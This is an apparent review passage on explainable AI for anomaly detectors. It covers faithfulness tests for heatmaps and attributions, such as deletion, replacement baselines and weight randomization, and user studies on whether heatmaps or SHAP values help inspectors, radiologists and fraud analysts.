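In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, a review that includes its own experiments, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) tried to limit the problem by explaining only detectors that perform well. For images, they used MVTec-AD's wire grids, the product on which their detector was most accurate. This rules out mismatches caused by a detector that can't find the defects, but an accurate detector may still rely on the wrong evidence.

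### Deleting what the explanation marks

A *deletion test* removes features from the input in the order given by the explanation, most relevant first, and recomputes the model's output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the more faithful the explanation. An *insertion test* starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order. The output should rise quickly if the explanation is faithful.

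*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses both tests on a classifier of electrical faults. It removes pieces of the same size for every explanation method, so no method benefits from the resolution of its maps. It also hides each piece by itself and checks whether the pieces with the most relevance cause the largest drops.

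Researchers have applied the idea to anomaly scores since at least 2019, when *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* tested whether its explanations were effective in reducing the score.

As in a Shapley calculation, removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. A simple replacement often works for a classifier. Tritscher and colleagues show a photograph of a dog with the animal covered by average pixel values, which leaves nothing to indicate a dog. The same replacement fails for an anomaly detector because a grey patch in a wire mesh is itself unlike any normal mesh. When they covered all the bent wires in a photograph with average values, the result still looked anomalous. The anomaly score may therefore stay high, or even rise, after the pixels are replaced, even if the explanation picked the right ones.

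The two-sensor detector shows how large this effect can be. Suppose both sensors read 3.5. They agree with each other but are unusually high, so the detector gives the reading a score of 12.89 and flags it. Replacing sensor 1's value with its average, 0, removes one of the two unusual values but raises the score to 64.47, five times as high, because the sensors now disagree.

### What to put in its place

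In 2018, Kauffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting a pixel's differences from the stored examples instead of the pixel itself. The score reaches the normal range once all the differences are gone. But the altered input is no longer an image, since a pixel can't equal several different stored values at once. The method also works only with detectors that compare pixels directly, so it can't be used with Deep SVDD.

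A more widely applicable option is to copy the missing region from the most similar normal image. When Tritscher and colleagues tried this on the wire grids, the copied wires did not line up with the rest of the mesh, so the replacement created new anomalies along its borders.

They also tried Takeishi and Kawahara's approach, which searches for nearby values that lower the detector's own score. The resulting images looked identical to the originals, including the bent wires, but the detector scored them as normal. Using these images instead of the average training image as baselines for integrated gradients raised agreement with the defect outlines from 64.1% to 96.2%. With SHAP, the same approach lowered agreement from 64.5% to 57.7%.

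The 96.2% suggests that the search changed pixels near the defects, but such replacements are risky in a deletion test because the search may lower the score by exploiting a weakness of the detector. In that case, the drop doesn't show that the replaced region caused the flag. One safeguard is to run the same search on other regions of the same size and see how far the score falls there.

A generative model can also fill in the removed parts of an input. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) used an *inpainter*, a network that completes missing parts of an image, which produced more plausible images than blurring or greying out. *Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation* (2024), from Tritscher's group at the University of Würzburg, uses diffusion models to help explain anomaly detectors.

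Even realistic replacements can give different results. At the two-sensor reading (0, 2), replacing sensor 1 with its average of 0 changes nothing. Replacing it with 1.8, the value that matches sensor 2, lowers the score from 21.05 to 4. The first test supports an explanation that gives sensor 1 no share, and the second supports one that gives it 17.05. A deletion test therefore favours explanations whose baseline matches its replacement, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a different replacement.

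A faithfulness test can start from a normal input and damage it, which avoids having to replace an anomaly with something normal. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a detector that learns an acceptable range for each feature. The test pushes the top-ranked features of normal records out of range and compares the rise in score with the rise from pushing out the same number of random features. The top-ranked features raised the score 1.5 times as much as the random ones on average, and raised it more on 69% of the records.

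The random comparison makes this more informative than a rise in score alone. But the ranking did no better than chance on nearly a third of the records. The test also doesn't explain why the detector flagged a particular anomaly, only which features could make a normal record anomalous.

Another way to avoid artificial gaps is to change the whole image realistically, as Kauffmann and colleagues did when they switched the resizing method.

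### An autoencoder that repairs its own input

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, a January 2026 study, uses the detector itself to produce the replacement. The detector monitors the sound of an industrial wood planer. The training set has 4,327 ten-second recordings of normal operation, and the test set has 3,235 recordings, including 105 of broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. The researchers converted each recording into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of 80 frequency bands in each of about 400 short time frames.

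They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one, which learned to fill in hidden patches covering 30% of the spectrogram. For both, the anomaly score was the average squared difference between the spectrogram and its reconstruction. Over five training runs, the ordinary autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 88.5% and the masked one 86.4%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

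The researchers applied six explanation methods to each model. One was the error map, which shows the reconstruction error at every point, and the others were based on gradients. They added up each heatmap over all frequencies to get one value per time frame and selected the frames with the highest values, for example the top 2%. They then replaced the selected frames with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and passed the altered recording through the autoencoder again. If E₁ is the reconstruction error before the replacement and E₂ the error after it, the faithfulness score is

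FF = max(1 − E₂/E₁, 0)

If the error falls from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6. If the error doesn't fall, the score is 0.

To measure plausibility separately, experts marked the seconds in which they could hear the fault in 46 of the anomalous recordings. The researchers left out recordings in which the fault was unclear, so the test covered only the easier cases. They compared the highest values in each heatmap with the marked seconds using an F-score, which is 1 if every marked second contains a peak and no other second does. The best score for the masked autoencoder was 0.63, from a plain gradient map, and the best for the ordinary one was 0.55, from its error map.

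The masked autoencoder also had higher faithfulness scores with every method, and its error map did best when only about the top 2% to 5% of frames were selected. The study shows these scores only in a graph.

However, the error map has a built-in advantage in this test. If the replacement hardly affects how the autoencoder reconstructs the recording, the error in the replaced frames drops to about zero and the error elsewhere stays the same. The faithfulness score is then the replaced frames' share of the original error. The error map selects the frames with the largest errors, so no other choice of the same number of frames could score higher. For example, if two frames have errors of 6 each and eight have errors of 1 each, replacing the first two gives a score of 12/20, or 0.6, while replacing any two of the others gives 2/20, or 0.1.

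In practice the second reconstruction will differ somewhat from the first, so the error map isn't certain to outperform the gradient methods. But outperforming them is weak evidence that it explains the detector better.

The test also assumes that the reconstruction is a normal version of the sound. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct some anomalies so well that they go undetected. A reconstruction could therefore keep part of a fault, and a lower error would only show that the autoencoder can reproduce the altered recording more easily. The two models' scores are also hard to compare because each autoencoder generates its own replacement sound. Filling the gaps with sound from the thousands of normal recordings would make the replacements independent of the detector.

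The formula also hides when a replacement creates a new anomaly, the problem peculiar to anomaly detection. If the new anomaly doubles the error, 1 − E₂/E₁ is −1, but the formula sets the score to 0, the same as for a replacement that has no effect.

A second version of the test replaces whole seconds, but only those that contain a peak and overlap with the experts' labels. If the detector responds to background noise outside the labelled seconds, the test leaves that noise in place, even when the heatmap correctly highlights it. This version therefore can't reveal that the detector relies on the wrong evidence, because it tests only what people already consider the fault.

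### Randomizing the network

Many heatmaps look convincing because they trace the edges of objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that such maps can look coherent even when they are unrelated to the model's decision. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or in stages, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't show what the network learned, because everything it learned is in the trained weights.

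Some popular methods failed tests of whether their explanations depend on the model's parameters. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation to be independent of the parameters, along with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the shape of a bird when several blocks of an image classifier had random weights.

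The two-sensor detector suggests a reason. At the reading (0, 2), relevance propagation gives sensor 2 the entire score because sensor 1 reads 0, whatever the weights in the whitening layer. The explanation would therefore fail the randomization test on this reading, even though it is correct for its baseline, the average reading. So a heatmap that stays similar after the weights are randomized is a reason for suspicion, but part of the similarity may come legitimately from the input.

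Extra comparisons can help separate these causes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, also compares the heatmaps of different random networks with one another, and compares heatmaps with the input. For a hurricane, the random models' heatmaps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's, so training had changed the explanation.

The result of a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of image classifiers, heatmaps of one type from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their most relevant tenths of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a similarity of 0.99, although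 their peaks are at opposite ends.

Nobody appears to have published this test for Deep SVDD, the hypersphere classifier or FCDD. The closest case is *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026), which explains a detector of unusual links in a changing network, such as unexpected messages between users. After the detector's weights were randomized, the new explanations had a correlation of 0.272 with the original ones, so the explanations did depend on the weights. But this detector is trained on both real links and artificial false ones, which makes it closer to a two-class classifier than to Deep SVDD.

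Running the test on Deep SVDD would require deciding whether to recompute the centre after randomizing the weights. Deep SVDD sets its centre to the average output of the untrained network, so even before training it measures how far an input is from the average normal example. With a recomputed centre, the randomized model might therefore still be a weak anomaly detector, and its heatmaps could reasonably resemble the trained model's. With the old centre, the score would measure the distance to an arbitrary point, and almost any explanation would change. Recomputing the centre seems more informative because it isolates what training added.

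Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the same way as the score does. In general, someone can alter a model's explanations without changing its outputs. Liznerski and colleagues expected FCDD to resist this better because its map is tied directly to its score, but they did not test this.

### When the tests disagree

Different tests of faithfulness can favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

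*Infidelity* treats the explanation as a prediction of how the output will respond to changes in the input. Let φ be the list of shares and I a change subtracted from the input x. Infidelity is the average, over many such changes, of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

which is zero if the shares predict every change correctly. The other two criteria look only at the features that the explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is the drop in output when only those features remain, so it should be small. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are removed, so it should be large.

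In their example, the input has four features and the model's output is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives the features exactly these shares, while B and C give them different ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each explanation.

| Explanation | Shares | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
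|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion has a different winner. A does better than C on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. B does better than C on sufficiency but also worse on comprehensiveness.

The disagreement arises because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the complete input lowers the output by 12, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1, and a single number per feature can't describe both facts.

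Anomaly scores can behave similarly. Suppose a screw has two scratches, and PatchCore's distances are 10 for one scratch, 9 for the other and 2 for the rest of the screw. The basic version of PatchCore then gives a score of 10. An explanation that marks only the first scratch has perfect sufficiency, because that scratch alone still produces a score of 10. But its comprehensiveness is only 1, because repairing that scratch lowers the score only to 9.

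Nekka and colleagues found the same kind of conflict on a real detector when they compared their own method with two others and a random explanation. Their combined measure of sufficiency and comprehensiveness is higher for better explanations. Temporal fidelity measures how much the output depends on the time step the explanation selects, compared with a randomly chosen one. Stability measures how similar the ranking of the evidence stays after a small change in the input.

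| Method | Combined measure | Temporal fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each link | 0.383 | 0.836 | 0.538 |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 1.842 | 0.405 |
| Nekka and colleagues' method | 0.286 | 1.601 | 0.913 |
| Random explanation | 0.201 | 0.973 | 0.002 |

The separate search is best on the combined measure, but worse than random at finding the time step that matters. Nekka and colleagues emphasize the stability of their method, but multiplying the gradient by the input does better on both measures of faithfulness. Stability doesn't make up for the difference, because a stable explanation can still be wrong.

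Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is correct in general. Requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately doesn't settle which changes to the input matter, so the choice of criterion has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness is the better criterion for an inspector who wants to know which scratches to polish away so that the screw passes, while sufficiency is more relevant for one who only needs enough evidence to confirm the flag.

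The results of any of these tests may also become outdated. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks the explanations of an isolation forest as the data change over time. This detector scores records by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. The paper concludes that detection performance, the structure of the explanations and their fidelity are distinct and need separate monitoring, so a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that last year's explanations still describe the detector's decisions.

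## Do heatmaps help inspectors judge flagged images?

Faithfulness tests compare a heatmap with the detector, without involving an inspector. To find out whether heatmaps improve decisions, researchers give some people only the AI's verdict and others the same verdict with a heatmap. The 32-person study of CONVAD lacked this comparison. Comparing heatmap users with people who have no AI would not show whether the heatmap helped, because the verdict alone could account for any difference.

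### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that heatmaps help, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two randomized experiments with professionals and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first study, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had 35 minutes and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. They also saw a quality score from the AI, and a score below 90 out of 100 suggested a defect. The final analysis covers 9,600 assessments by 48 workers, of whom 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw a heatmap.

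Senoner and colleagues used a one-class detector, but not a deep one. They gave it no defective boards to learn from, and it compared each photograph with photographs of good boards using a standard measure of image similarity. Its heatmap coloured each pixel by how much it differed from the good boards. Because the heatmap and the score came from much the same comparison, the heatmap is less likely to be an unfaithful explanation than one produced for Deep SVDD.

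In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked the same 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. Of the radiologists, 61 saw only the AI's score and 52 also saw a heatmap. The AI was an ordinary supervised classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective items that people caught and the share of good items they passed. The third row follows from the first two.

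| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Good items wrongly rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

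Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. The groups were small, so the true effects could plausibly be from about 3 to 12 points for the workers and about 1 to 8 for the radiologists. Workers took about 5 seconds per board and radiologists between 10 and 11 seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

Almost all of the workers' improvement came from accepting correct scores. The AI scored 195 of the 200 boards correctly. By the rates in the table, the average worker wrongly overruled it on about 13 of those boards without a heatmap and about 3 with one. On the five boards the AI got wrong, the average worker left 0.7 errors uncorrected without a heatmap and 0.2 with one.

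The heatmaps therefore mainly kept workers from overriding the AI when it was right. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score would have done 7 points better if they had always followed it. Workers who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI, and 19 of the 26 beat it.

The figures for how often inspectors overruled the detector when it was wrong come from only five images, three false alarms and two missed defects. Much of the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% could therefore be due to how those particular boards looked.

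The radiologists' results are more mixed. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, well above the AI's 71.4%. Heatmaps helped them by reducing false alarms on X-rays without lesions. But when the AI was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often than those without. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help people catch the AI's mistakes, though the AI again made only five errors, so this difference may be due to chance.

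A likely reason for the contrast is that the factory workers could check the marked area more easily than the radiologists could. A factory worker can compare the marked component with the same component in the reference picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same chest without the lesion, and healthy chests differ a lot from one another.

Expertise seems to matter less. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task online with people who had no experience of the work. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.4% with no AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The heatmap added about 6 points, nearly as much as it did for the Siemens workers. About half of those who started the study dropped out or failed the researchers' criteria, so the remaining 430 were probably more careful than average. Still, the result suggests the heatmap helped mainly by showing people where to look.

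If so, the experiments give little evidence about whether a heatmap has to be faithful to be useful. An arrow pointing to the defect might have helped just as much, even if its placement had nothing to do with the score. Both experiments also used whatever heatmaps the AI produced, good or bad, so we can't tell from them what happens when a heatmap points to the wrong place.

### A box in the wrong place

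Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) deliberately misplaced highlights in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Participants played quality inspectors in a chocolate factory. Each image showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, and they had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty. Before each image, they saw a message with the AI's verdict, faulty or okay. In one block of trials they saw only this message, and in another a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had flagged the mould.

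The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves instead of using a detector, so they could control separately whether the verdict was right and whether the box was in the right place. The verdict was right in 80% of the trials. In an eighth of those trials, the message correctly reported a faulty mould, but the box marked an intact bar elsewhere.

Each experiment had 30 participants from a university's volunteer pool. The first used six kinds of fault, some easy to spot, such as air bubbles. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind, and made the lighting uniform. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions.

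| The AI's verdict and box | Share of trials | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mould flagged, box on the fault | 46.7% | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Faulty mould flagged, box elsewhere | 10% | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Faulty mould passed, no box | 10% | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Good mould passed, no box | 23.3% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
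| Good mould flagged, box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

The boxes had a statistically significant effect only in the first two rows. A box on the fault almost eliminated missed fractures, but a misplaced box made people miss more than half of the fractures, even though the AI had correctly flagged the chocolate as faulty.

People missed about as many faults when the AI put the box in the wrong place as when it wrongly passed a faulty mould. A correct warning without a box made people search harder and find more faults, but a misplaced box cancelled that benefit.

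Over all trials, the boxes still reduced errors, from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, because correct boxes were far more common than misplaced ones. In the second experiment, among faulty moulds that the AI flagged, correct boxes prevented about 31 errors per 100 and misplaced boxes caused about 25. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if about 55% of the boxes were misplaced, compared with 18% in the experiments.

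That calculation assumes that people react the same way however often the boxes are wrong, which is doubtful. Müller and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on visual cues that were usually right, and were then more easily misled by the occasional wrong one. Inspectors who are used to accurate heatmaps may likewise be less prepared for an inaccurate one.

### Where people looked

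An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. In the second experiment, when the AI had correctly flagged a mould, a misplaced box reduced the time they spent searching the other bars from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds. They looked at the fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. When the box was on the fault, they looked at the fault in 94% of trials, compared with 74% without a box.

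Their total decision time hardly changed when the boxes were misplaced, because they spent less time searching but more time looking at the box. A factory that measured only its inspectors' decision times would not notice the problem.

Müller and colleagues conclude that people checked the box, found an intact bar, and decided that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. This differs from blind trust, because anyone who simply accepted the AI's verdict would have been right in every one of these trials. People may not have realised that an AI can be right about a fault even when its explanation is wrong. They may also have been saving effort, since looking at one bar is much quicker than looking at 81. Few participants did almost no searching, and the amount varied gradually from person to person.

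The same shortcut works well on false alarms. When the AI flagged a good mould in the second experiment, the box cut the average decision time from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without increasing errors. In most factories false alarms would be far more frequent than in these experiments, where two thirds of the moulds were faulty. If one circuit board in 1,000 were defective, for example, the Siemens detector would produce about 19 false alarms for every defect it caught. Inspectors would learn that a glance at the marked area is nearly always enough, and that habit makes them miss a fault when the highlight is misplaced.

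A misplaced highlight can also be faithful to the detector. If Kauffmann and colleagues' detector relied on the border of the open zipper, its heatmap was accurate. An inspector would notice an open zipper anyway. But if the defect were a hairline crack, a detector that relied on the wrong evidence could lead the inspector to dismiss a correct flag, because its faithful heatmap would highlight the wrong place.

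The experiments are good evidence of how people react to a misplaced highlight, but they don't measure how often a real detector would produce one. The participants were not trained inspectors, the faults were small and confined to one bar, and a neat red box is easier to read than a blurry heatmap. The effect has also been seen in mammography. Müller and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to declare patients free of cancer when the cancer was elsewhere in the image.

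### Sixty-eight user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps for neural networks that classify images or perform related tasks, such as answering questions about them. It excludes simulated highlights, so it leaves out the chocolate experiments, which Müller also led. The search for studies was in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues' paper appeared.

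Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps improved performance in 26 of these, had no effect in 33 and made performance worse in 14. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. The counts also don't reflect the size of each effect, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. Müller warns against giving the percentages much weight and concentrates on the conditions under which heatmaps helped.

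Whether heatmaps helped depended most on the task. Benefits were more common when people judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether it was biased, than when they judged the image, as an inspector does.

In tasks that asked people about the AI itself, heatmaps mostly helped when the AI was wrong. A heatmap that marks the background shows that the AI is using something it shouldn't, which its answer alone might not reveal. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues from 2020 and 2022, participants who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject it completely. Heatmaps did not help people understand why an AI confused two similar species of fox, because the AI relied on the fox in either case.

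In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right, and even then rarely. A correct AI is likely to be using features that are also useful to a person, so marking them can help. When the AI is wrong, the heatmap marks the evidence for a wrong answer. Even with a correct AI, heatmaps did not help people match everyday objects with labels, which is easy without help, or estimate a person's exact age from a photograph. People presumably already knew where the wrinkles were, and the hard part was turning them into an age.

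The zipper heatmap would therefore be useful to an engineer debugging the detector but risky for an inspector to rely on when judging the zipper. A study that finds heatmaps useful for debugging is not evidence that inspectors should be shown them.

The review does not test defect inspection directly. Müller had to exclude studies in which people searched for a target, because they compared people who had both an AI and a heatmap with people who had neither. Heatmaps should help most in this kind of task, where the difficulty is knowing where to look. That may be why the Siemens workers benefited so clearly while so many of the reviewed studies found no benefit.

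The medical studies are harder to reconcile. In the review, heatmaps usually did not help medical experts classify images, but they reduced false alarms among Senoner and colleagues' radiologists. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital diagnoses in which explanations brought a gain of only 1.5 points over an AI without them. They suggest that the gain was small because participants also saw deliberately biased models, which could have lowered their trust. In a hospital, clinicians might instead trust a biased model too much, because no one would have told them it was biased.

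The review covers supervised classifiers and similar networks, so its figures don't apply to one-class detectors. A one-class heatmap may also be harder to interpret, because the reader isn't looking for anything as specific as a lung lesion.

### Opposite mistakes from the same cause

In the chocolate experiments, highlights led people to reject a correct verdict, but several studies in Müller's review found that they can also lead people to accept a wrong one. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps improved medical experts' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that heatmaps made people worse at telling similar dog breeds apart in images chosen to fool the AI. Müller suspects that the heatmaps nudged people who did not know the breeds into agreeing with the AI even when it was wrong.

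Both mistakes start when people's attention is drawn to the marked area. The effect then probably depends on what they find there. People can easily see that a chocolate bar is intact, so a box around it discredits the AI. A heatmap may make an ambiguous shadow on a medical image look more suspicious, which makes the AI more convincing. Müller and colleagues similarly explain why false alarms did so little harm in their experiments and so much in earlier research with X-rays, luggage and camouflaged targets. For a one-class detector, this suggests that heatmaps are safest on products where every visible deviation is a defect, and riskier on materials such as wood or leather, where normal pieces vary.

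A heatmap can also make people overlook the areas it doesn't highlight. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave chess players heatmaps of the important pieces. One type helped them choose their moves, but two others, which marked too few or too many positions, made their choices worse.

People also misread what the marked features mean. Balayn and colleagues (2022) found that developers tended to assume a feature was relevant if the AI had used it for a correct prediction and irrelevant if the prediction was wrong. Some found an apparent problem in a few examples and stopped looking for others. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that people could not always tell from heatmaps whether a network had relied on the picture or on a caption printed in it.

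Heatmaps may also increase agreement with the AI at the wrong times. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. For an anomaly detector, that would mean more trust in scores just above the threshold and less in scores far above it.

In some of the reviewed studies, including one with experts looking for mines in sonar images, heatmaps slowed people down. The Siemens workers and the radiologists were not slower, and the chocolate inspectors were faster. A heatmap saves time if it shortens the search, but takes extra time if people have to work out what it means.

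### Why quality scores predict so little

Researchers usually rank explanation methods with automated scores, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. Müller reports that these scores are typically inconsistent with the results of user studies. This applies to scores for faithfulness and to scores for how well a heatmap matches the areas people consider important.

The chocolate experiments suggest one reason. A correctly placed box reduced missed faults by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and by 31 in the second. The boxes were equally accurate in both, so any automated score would have been the same. The benefit was larger in the second because fractures are harder to find without help. Comparing a heatmap with a detector or a defect outline cannot measure how well the inspector would have done alone.

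An average score also hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose one method marks the defect exactly on 80% of boards and an intact component on the other 20%, while another always marks a large area that includes the defect. Both could have the same average pixel AUROC, but the first would sometimes send inspectors to the wrong component, while the second would only make them search a larger area. For inspection, it would be more useful to report how often the brightest part of the map misses the defect completely.

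Better heatmaps do not always lead to better decisions. In several studies in Müller's review, distorting heatmaps or making them highlight irrelevant areas usually had little effect on people's performance. People estimated ages about equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps, probably because neither kind helped. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily understood heatmaps could make people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. A method that produces more plausible heatmaps could therefore score better on every benchmark while making its users less critical.

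Showing people what the AI has found as well as where seems to help more than showing only where. In every study in the review that combined heatmaps with concepts or similar example images, the combination did better than the heatmap alone. Most of these studies were introducing the combined method, so the researchers had an interest in making it look good. For one-class detectors, the reference picture that the Siemens workers had beside every board is a simple version of this approach.

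### Heatmaps in a working inspection tool

Tools that show inspectors the heatmaps of modern one-class detectors are coming into use. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) describe one for metal parts, developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Inspectors previously looked at photographs in an image viewer and recorded their decisions in a separate spreadsheet. In the new tool, a detector trained only on normal parts produces a heatmap, and a second model outlines each suspicious region. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts the outlines and then makes a separate decision about the part. The tool was in initial testing when the paper appeared in August 2026, and the researchers had not yet measured its effect on inspection time or consistency.

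Its users will probably see more wrong verdicts than the Siemens workers did. Szklarzewski and colleagues tested 19 detectors on photographs of small, reflective parts with defects such as gouges and nicks. When they pooled photographs with different colour profiles, the best detector had an F1 of 0.68 for defective parts. The Siemens detector had an F1 of 0.91, even though defects made up a smaller share of its test images, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. The detectors' ranking also changed with the colour profile, with PatchCore first on one of the three profiles but in the lower half on another.

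Asking inspectors to judge the part separately from the outline might prevent the mistake people made in the chocolate experiments, because rejecting an outline wouldn't automatically pass the part. An experiment with deliberately misplaced outlines could test this.

Such a test would be worthwhile because the laboratory plans to retrain its detectors on the inspectors' decisions. If a misplaced highlight leads an inspector to pass a defective part, the part's photograph can end up among the normal training images. A nearest-neighbour detector such as PatchCore would then store the defect in its memory bank and give the next part with the same defect a low anomaly score.

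## Do feature attributions help analysts handle alerts?

A bank's fraud analyst often can't check an alert against the payment record, which doesn't show who was using the card, whereas an inspector can check a highlighted component by looking at the circuit board. For payment records, an attribution is a ranked list of features, such as the amount or the delivery address, each with its share of the score. Most experiments on whether such lists help people used alerts from supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both classes, so the results apply only indirectly to one-class detectors.

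### SHAP and the confidence score

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 participants, mostly students, using tasks that stood in for fraud alerts. In the first, 102 undergraduates judged whether a classifier was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the classifier's confidence score. They judged each of ten cases twice, first without SHAP values and then with them.

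Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not significant, and a further test showed that any true difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. Participants reported about the same mental effort either way. However, they answered each case once before they saw the SHAP values, so some may have kept their first answer.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each case with SHAP to one group and without it to another. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades from 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of SHAP ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

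SHAP values did affect people's reasoning. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. But in the written reflections after the first experiment, participants cited the model's confidence score more often than anything except the facts of the case. If a SHAP value seemed wrong, they typically adjusted the confidence score in their heads. Weerts and colleagues worry about this reliance on confidence scores because the scores are often poorly calibrated. For example, a model might give a group of payments a 90% chance of being fraudulent when far fewer than 90% of them are.

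### Similar past cases

The same researchers then tried showing analysts how similar alerts had turned out. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes their method, which finds past cases with known outcomes and plots them around the new alert. More similar cases appear closer to it, and colours show which ones were real fraud. If most of the nearby cases were false alarms, the new alert is probably one too.

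Cases can be similar in their features or in their SHAP values. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 have similar features, but a model with a rule at $10,000 may score them very differently, and comparing their SHAP values would show this.

Weerts and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation without people. They assumed that a user's confidence in an alert would be

c = Σⱼ (yⱼ/dⱼ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼ)

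where yⱼ is 1 if past case j was a true alert and 0 if it was a false alarm, and dⱼ is its distance from the new alert. Two frauds at distances 1 and 2 and a false alarm at distance 4 give a confidence of 0.86. On three of four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, this number mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence did. On the fourth, the income data, it did worse on average.

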